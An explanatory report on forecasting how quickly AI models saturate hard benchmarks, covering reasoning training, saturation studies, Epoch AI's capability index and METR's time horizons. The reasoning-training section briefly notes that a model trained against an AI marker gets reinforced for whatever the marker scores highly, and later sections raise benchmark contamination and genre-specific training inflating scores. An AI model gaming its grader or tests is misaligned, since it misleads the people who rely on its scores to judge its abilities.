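# Forecasting how fast AI systems master hard, unsolved benchmarks under new training methods

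## Hard benchmarks, reasoning training and the forecasting question

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be science questions, bugs to fix in real software, visual puzzles or problems in research mathematics. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and forecasters use past scores to estimate what later models will be able to do.

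In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Other developers followed with similar models. Since then the best scores on several very hard benchmarks have risen from almost nothing to near the maximum, in one case in under a year. People who study these scores disagree about whether this pace will last and how much it implies for AI outside the tests.

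### What "hard" and "unsolved" mean

Some benchmark designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI models cannot. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two solved it. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions or stated goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026).

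Other designers want questions that most specialists can't answer. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, recalls that its makers had experts try one another's questions to check that the chemistry was hard for physicists. Humanity's Last Exam extends the idea to expert questions from many subjects, and Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath extends it to research-level mathematics.

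Somebody already knows the answers to all of these benchmarks, so "unsolved" means only that no AI model could yet do the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* instead consists of research problems that no mathematician has solved, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. A model that solved even one of them would have done something no mathematician has done, whereas a high score on Tier 4 shows that a model has caught up with some very able people.

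Designers also misjudge difficulty. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. He meant it to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before he released it.

Saturation is the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs on real software, was close to this by March 2026. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found the five best models within 1.3 percentage points of one another, although the same models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA's hardest subset. When scores are equal but low, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call it stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.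 This happened on ARC-AGI-3, where four leading models scored between 0 and 0.37% at launch, but the leaders were tens of points apart by December 2026.

### How reasoning training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can plausibly continue a proof or a program because its training text contained many of both, but it has been trained to produce likely text rather than correct answers.

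Developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that an automatic check accepts. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If four solutions pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common version of the method weights each solution by its reward minus that average, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the four passing solutions slightly more probable and the steps in the twelve failures slightly less. It repeats this process over a very large number of problems.

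If all sixteen solutions fail or all sixteen pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model already sometimes solves.

Reasoning training also needs a checker that is cheap to run, fast and hard to fool. Such checkers exist for numerical answers, programs with a set of tests and puzzles with one solution, but not for essays or business plans. Human markers are too slow for the volume, and if another AI model does the marking, training will reinforce whatever the marker scores highly, good or bad. The first large gains would therefore probably come in mathematics and programming. This fits Burnham's recollection that some mathematics benchmarks saturated as soon as o1 appeared, while GPQA scores jumped but still had room to rise. He dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its creation.

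The checker in this example looks only at the final answer, so the model can reach it by any method. Solutions in which the model tries a second method or corrects its own mistake pass more often and tend to be longer, so the written reasoning, or chain of thought, grows as training goes on. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained in this way to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Every extra step uses more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Users can often choose how much inference compute to buy, and it can be expensive. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize put the cost of one model's run on one benchmark at about $26,000.

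o1-preview brought longer reasoning and higher spending per answer to the public together, which makes it difficult to say afterwards how much of a gain came from better training and how much from more computation. ARC Prize (2025) ranks the change with the invention of large language models themselves. That is the judgement of an organisation whose own benchmark registered the change early, but few people in the field would call it a small one.

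### How quickly the hard benchmarks fell

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the newest scores, which the foundation announced on 4 December 2026. For ARC-AGI-2, the table compares the winners of two consecutive yearly contests, and for the other two benchmarks it starts from the best score at launch.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Latest score | Time between | Changes in tasks or test conditions |
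|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) | About a year | Contest entries in both years, so not directly comparable with scores of commercial models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, reported December 2026) | About eight months to the model's release | At launch, one prompt for all models and no custom software; latest score from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes |
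| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | 50 problems at launch; a corrected set of 43 since June 2026 |

A harness is the software that controls a model's tools, memory, prompts and limits during a test. It matters a good deal on ARC-AGI-3, where Faisal gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

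Some of these figures are better supported than others. The winning team's own announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms the 91.25%. The 81.2% comes from Faisal's news report and deserves more caution. The release date of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *AI #195* (2026) described the model as a recent arrival in mid-November. For Tier 4, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the launch score in September 2026, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (2026) reported the later one. The two Tier 4 scores are not exactly comparable because the problem set changed, but no plausible correction would account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

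The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 also affects how to interpret rising scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the model took, then squares the result, with a maximum of 100% per level. A model that completes a level in ten times as many actions as that player earns 1% for it, and one that takes twice as many earns 25%. A model can therefore raise its score substantially by using fewer actions on games it could already finish.

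Scores rose very unevenly between these two points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Its successor reached 7.8% about three months later, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) by the newsletter writer Alberto. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. A straight line through the first weeks' scores would have put saturation decades away.

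### How common saturation is

ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are famous partly because scores on them rose so fast, so they are a poor guide to benchmarks in general. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 widely used text-based benchmarks. For each, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large.

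By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9).

That "nearly half" depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions in each test with its square root, which they did to stop a few giant benchmarks from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the test's index is about 0.86 (high) when it is counted as 20 questions, but about 0.05 (low) when it is counted as 400. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts instead, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about what share are saturated. The formula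 also has no term for closeness to the maximum score, so a high index could reflect either saturation or stagnation.

Older benchmarks were not clearly more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks under 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those over 60 months, a difference too small to rule out chance. This could mean that new benchmarks now saturate almost immediately, but the sample may also understate saturation among old ones. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, observed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Akhtar and colleagues needed up-to-date scores, so their sample must have excluded some of the most saturated benchmarks.

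Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private test questions gave no protection is even weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of the same age. The researchers gave ARC-AGI as an example, but Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Deveci and Ataman used a cruder test that is easier to interpret. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported up to August 2025 and checked whether any of the three companies' models had scored above 80%. At least one had on 27 of the benchmarks. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, so models had passed 80% on almost all the older ones. Deveci and Ataman relied on the companies' own scores and could not say how much of this was due to ability and how much to contamination, meaning the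 presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

### Three different forecasts

"How fast is AI improving?" can mean when a particular benchmark will saturate, how fast AI is progressing in general, or when a particular unsolved problem will be solved. People switch between these questions, often within a paragraph, but the evidence for each is different.

The date a benchmark saturates depends on its scoring rule, the harness, the number of faulty questions, and how hard developers are trying to raise their scores. In mid-2026 Alberto remarked, with some irony about the habit of extending lines on charts, that ARC-AGI-3 was on course to saturate by the end of the year. He was right for runs with the provider's adapter, but in the standard harness the best score in early December was still 81.2%. Forecasters need to state the test conditions in advance so that others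 can judge whether they were right.

Forecasters usually estimate the general rate of progress from an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. This rate is an average, so a large gain on one test can leave it almost unchanged. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous ARC-AGI-3 record, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on material of the same genre as ARC-AGI-3. This is possible because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, but Witness results cannot show what was in the training data, and one private benchmark is weak evidence either way.

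A single unsolved problem may have no trend to extend. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He added that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Whether or not that proof holds up, the problem had no earlier series of rising scores from which anyone could have predicted the date. Predicting which problem on a long list will be solved, and in which month, is much harder than predicting how many will be solved in a year, because nobody knows how difficult an open problem is until somebody has solved it.

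Forecasters disagree mostly about the overall rate of progress, and there are four main views. Some hold that reasoning training sped up AI progress in 2024 and that the faster rate will continue. Others expect a slowdown, because the early gains came from scaling up a new and cheap form of training, and developers cannot keep multiplying its budget at the same pace. A third group expects progress to speed up again because AI systems now help build their successors. A fourth group thinks the gains are real but narrower than the scores suggest, and largest on tasks that a machine can check or that resemble the training material.

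## How many test scores become one rate of progress

No benchmark stays useful long enough to show a trend over many years. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was a good test in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11%, the much larger Llama 2-70B scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 92%. Later models could improve on GPT-4's score by at most eight points. The OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a hard American mathematics competition, was too difficult to be useful that year, as even GPT-4 scored only 1%. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on it and 25% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which published the data for these scores with its index, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

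A long trend therefore has to combine several benchmarks, and linking them requires models tested on more than one. GPT-4's scores of 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME show roughly how much harder the mock AIME is. With enough such overlaps, researchers can compare LLaMA-7B with GPT-5 even though the two models have no test in common here.

### One ability per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They give each AI model one number for its latent ability, θ, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty b and a steepness a. The expected score is then

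chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its graph is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model whose ability is 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, one 10 points above should score 88%, and one 20 points above should score 98%. The first 5 points add 23 percentage points to the score, while the last 10 add only 10.

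In item response theory, psychologists use the same kind of equation to compare students who sat different exams. Their version gives every question its own difficulty. Ho and colleagues had only overall scores for many benchmarks, so they treated each benchmark as a single question and the chance of success as its expected percentage score. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence on the results without adding any evidence.

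How steeply a benchmark's score rises with ability depends largely on how varied its questions are. The LessWrong essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability. A varied set covers a wider range with fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On ARC-AGI, with a steepness of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a steepness of 0.08, it needs about 35.

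### Fitting the curves and choosing the scale

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a program has to estimate all of them together. It starts from arbitrary values, predicts every score, and adjusts the values to reduce the gaps between the predictions and the real scores. Suppose it has fitted the curves for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and a new model scores 72% on the first and 65% on the second. The ARC-AGI score alone would imply an ability of about 150, and the WeirdML score about 153. The program's estimate will be much nearer 150, because a change of a few points in ability changes the expected ARC-AGI score more than the expected WeirdML score.

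Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if someone adds 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves all the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI, the continuously updated public version of the method, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gap of about 0.84 becomes 20 points.

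Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible abilities. Claude Fable 5, for example, has an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. The two anchor models have no range because their values are fixed by definition. The new method includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% fits a wide range of abilities.

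Adding new results changes the fitted score of every model, including old ones. An early edition of the index put OpenAI's o3 at 144.3, and the September 2026 edition puts it at 147.1. Calculating a trend with a starting score from one edition and an ending score from the other would produce an error equal to more than two months of recent progress.

A single number per model is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

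### Why steady progress looks sudden on a hard test

Solving the equation for ability gives b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a for a model that scores p. The logarithm is −2.94 at a score of 5% and +2.94 at 95%, so a model that scores 5% must gain 5.9/a points of ability to saturate the benchmark at 95%. Dividing that by the number of points gained per year gives the number of years this takes.

This calculation leaves out the years a benchmark spends near zero. If a benchmark is far too hard for the best models at first, the top score may stay at 0% for four years and then reach 95% in just over a year, even though ability has grown at the same rate throughout.

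The time a benchmark takes to go from 5% to 95% depends as much on how steeply its scores rise with ECI as on the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, that climb would take two years on ARC-AGI and just over five on WeirdML. At 6 points a year, it would take nearly five years on ARC-AGI and about twelve on WeirdML.

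### FrontierMath Tier 4 as a worked example

The Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In the logarithmic terms above, that is a rise of 6.65, from −2.94 to 3.71. Over the same period, the ECI frontier rose by about 19.5 points, from 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro to about 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing 6.65 by 19.5 gives a steepness of about 0.34.

With that steepness, raising a score from 5% to 95% takes about 17 points of ability, which is about 15 months of progress at 14 points a year and nearly three years at 6. The table shows the expected scores at each rate, counting from when the best model reaches 50%.

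| Time from the 50% mark | Expected score at 14 points a year | Expected score at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 1 year before | 0.8% | 11% |
| 6 months before | 8% | 26% |
| At the mark | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months after | 92% | 74% |
| 1 year after | 99% | 89% |

According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the main scores cover 41 of the 43 corrected problems, leaving out the two that are public. An expected score of 0.8% on those 41 is about a third of one problem, so at the faster rate the best model would usually solve none of them a year before it solved half. Earlier progress would be even harder to see, because the improvement from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the expected score on this curve from 0.004% to only 0.014%.

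I calculated the curve from its two ends, so the scores in between offer a modest check.

The curve implies scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 90% for Claude Fable 5. Their actual scores were about 75% and 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The curve does badly on Claude Opus 5, implying 87% when the model scored 73.2% in an OpenAI table that the software company Vellum reproduced. Opus 5 is less than one ECI point below Fable 5, so general ability cannot explain the gap of almost 15 percentage points between their scores.

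The estimate of 0.34 also has weaknesses. The midway correction of the problem set followed an audit that found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, and the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reported that the correction raised scores for all models. If the best model of July 2025 would have scored 10% on the corrected problems, the steepness falls to 0.30 and the climb at 14 points a year takes about 17 months. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41 problems, and one more failure would also have lowered the steepness to 0.30.

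The more serious limitation is that this value comes from scores that weren't available in July 2025. A forecaster at the time would have had to use another benchmark's steepness. ARC-AGI's would have implied a rise from 5% to 95% in two years, and WeirdML's in more than five. Ho and colleagues also note that when almost every score on a new benchmark is near zero, the fit probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty because those scores provide little information. The formula is therefore much better for explaining a sudden rise afterwards than for predicting when it will happen.

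### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It has skilled people do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

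A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks. Its curve would then imply success on about 78% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about 25 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work will care more about the 80% horizon, which can be several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take humans, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

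The curve has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas the ECI's difficulties are inferred from AI models' scores.

Ability scores and METR's time horizons agree closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Most individual benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. The line gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. It also implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, approximately, which is close to the 5 points in Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

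### The missing unit

On the ECI, the step from 130 to 140 is the same size as the step from 140 to 150 only because the method assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but nothing outside the statistical model shows that the steps are equal.

Rescaling the ECI can make the speed-up of 2024 disappear. Suppose each point above 135, roughly where the frontier stood when reasoning models arrived, counted as only 6/14 of a point. The frontier would then rise by 6 points a year both before and after their arrival. Tier 4's steepness would go up from 0.34 to 0.80, but its expected scores would stay the same on every date. Expected scores would also stay the same for any other benchmark whose useful range lies entirely above or below 135. Fast progress on moderately steep tests therefore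 produces the same scores as slow progress on very steep ones.

Only benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 135 can distinguish these two accounts, because their curves would have a kink on the redrawn scale. Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range to help much. WeirdML is one of the few that are wide enough, and Epoch AI checked it and found no speed-up, but that is only one benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. We would expect this if some of the apparent speed-up came from the tests, but it does not prove that any of it did.

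The objection also applies to time horizons. Minutes are a real unit of task length, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. METR's figures put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI it was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Most people would find the ECI description more sensible, which is a reason to count doublings of the horizon instead of minutes, although counting doublings is also a choice of scale.

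The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears, because the same artefact may affect both. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while its longer ones require many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single steps barely changes, but its chance of completing a 70-step task doubles from 24% to 49%. Longer tasks can therefore show larger differences between models. Steady improvement would look faster once the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which happened at about the time reasoning models appeared. The ECI added many new tests of multi-step reasoning in the same period. For this reason, both measures could rise faster from 2024 even if the underlying rate of improvement had not changed.

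### What holds on any scale

The objection doesn't affect rankings or comparisons of dates, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. The frontier passed that level in early March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. The 90% range for its ECI, 154.7 to 159.7, implies a lag of three to seven months, but that uncertainty comes from the scores, not from the choice of unit.

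The choice of scale also has fairly little effect on saturation times over short extrapolations. Doubling every number on the ECI would double the yearly rate and halve each benchmark's steepness, so the time from 5% to 95% would stay the same. Stretching the scale unevenly also changes the forecast little when models are already partway up a benchmark's curve, since their recent scores show how quickly they are climbing it. It matters much more for a benchmark far above the frontier, because the forecaster has to extend a straight line beyond the data, and a trend that is straight on the original scale would curve on the stretched one.

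"Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only with a unit, such as ECI points or doublings of the time horizon. Showing that AI itself began to improve twice as fast requires evidence that does not depend on how the tests are combined into one scale, such as results on a broad benchmark that models could already partly do before 2024 and did not saturate afterwards.

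## The view that reasoning training set a lasting, faster rate

People who hold this view believe that reasoning training caused frontier AI capabilities to start improving faster in 2024, and that the faster rate has lasted. Their evidence comes mainly from METR's time horizons and from the ECI, which Epoch AI has checked three times for a change of pace. Both series support a faster rate since 2024, but its cause is harder to establish.

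### The first estimate: a bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of these, 17 set a new ECI record when they came out, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104 points to Gemini 3 Pro at 154. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments, joined at a bend, to those 17 scores. A program tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and, for each date, found the two slopes that minimised the squared errors.

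The best date for the change in rate was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of about 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which score how closely each line fits and subtract a penalty for every adjustable number. The bent line scored better on both. By the Bayesian criterion, the data were 5.7 times as probable under the bent line, so someone who began undecided between the two would end up about 85% confident in the bend. That is moderate support, and it is probably slightly overstated, because the penalty treats the date of the bend as one ordinary number, even though picking the best of 5,000 dates gives the line more freedom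 than that.

Epoch AI also resampled the data and refitted the line each time to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% range was 6 to 11 points a year for the slower rate and 13 to 18 for the faster one. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and estimates of the bend's date ranged from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. There is better evidence that a speed-up happened than for its size or date. Epoch AI had not yet compared the bent line with a curve that steepens gradually.

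### Eight curves, judged on later data

That comparison came in April 2026, in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in FrontierMath, the OTIS Mock AIME and other tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, the only one of the four that showed no speed-up

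Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | The level can jump and the slope can change |
| Line with at most one bend | Two connected straight segments, if the data justify them | The slope can change, but the level can't jump |
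| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate approaches a constant percentage rise each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

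For METR's series y is already a logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A flexible curve can match past scores and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date and measured the curve's errors in predicting later scores. It then added the next observation and repeated the procedure until the data ran out. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. A longer horizon would have been a harder test of forecasting, but there was too little data for one.

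The scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 illustrate one step. If the window closes with the release of o1 in December 2024, seven models have set an ECI record by then, starting with GPT-4. A single straight line through all seven rises by 8.4 points a year and predicts a score of 139.5 for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The reasoning split fits a separate line to the only two reasoning models among them, o1-mini and o1. That line rises by 23 points a year and predicts 150.2. o3 scored 147.1. Across the three models that set records in the six months after the window closes, the root-mean-square error is 6.7 points for the single line and 4.8 for the split, so the split does better at this step even though its slope is much too steep.

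A cluster of releases can look like faster progress because it adds points to the chart. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered releases and another that filled in a value for every day between records. Its main conclusions held in all four.

Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

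Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI tested the ranking by dropping single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the data, and counting how often another curve came out ahead. It concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

This matters for anyone who expects the faster rate to last, because some of the rival curves keep getting steeper. For example, a quadratic through the scores of GPT-4, o1 and Claude Fable 5 looks much like the split up to mid-2026. It is about 3 points above the straight line for reasoning models by mid-2027 and about 8 points above by mid-2028. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting model in June 2026 was already 8 points wide, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from a single model's score in 2027.

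None of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling, either. A logistic curve would, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason for leaving it out of the analysis of time horizons. METR has seen no slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling a lot. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it also means that the success of the reasoning split isn't evidence against a ceiling.

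### Nearly two years on the same line

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted the two lines again. The slower line rises 6 points a year and is fitted to the ten models without reasoning training that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The faster line rises 14 points a year and is fitted to thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The slower rate was 8 points a year in the first analysis. It is lower now partly because the new series starts in 2023 and so leaves out a rise of almost 15 points in just over three months, from Gopher to GPT-3.5.

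The new data are the best evidence so far that the faster rate has lasted. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The two rates are this close partly by luck, since starting from o1 instead of o1-mini would lower the first to 11.5. But there is no sign of a slowdown with either starting point.

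For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This doesn't affect the steeper line, because the record-setting models of that period were all reasoning models. But it means the slower line stops in February 2025, so later comparisons rely on an extrapolation of what developers would have achieved without reasoning training.

Nor are Epoch AI's three analyses three independent confirmations. They use successive editions of one index and largely the same models.

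### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons offer a partly separate check, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it published doubling times for three overlapping periods. Square brackets in the table show METR's intervals where it gave them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, enlarged task set | Doubling time, original task set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
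|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days [162–223] | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days [107–161] | 165.3 days [129–211] | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the periods before and after 2024 differ more than the first and last rows suggest. The last row is the least certain because it rests on the fewest models and METR gave no interval for it. The enlarged task set has no results for pre-2023 models, so METR used its older estimates for them in the first row.

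The choice of tasks affects the trend considerably. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

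Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A trend across many models is less vulnerable to such errors, unless they all shift the newest models' estimates in the same direction.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by more than those of older ones. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and most of the other reasonable choices METR tried lowered them too. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the tasks it had made public. METR also suspects that it has overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

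These problems are too small to explain the speed-up. The horizon has doubled about eight times since early 2024. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 92. A 40% cut lengthens it to about 98 days, still half the doubling time since 2019.

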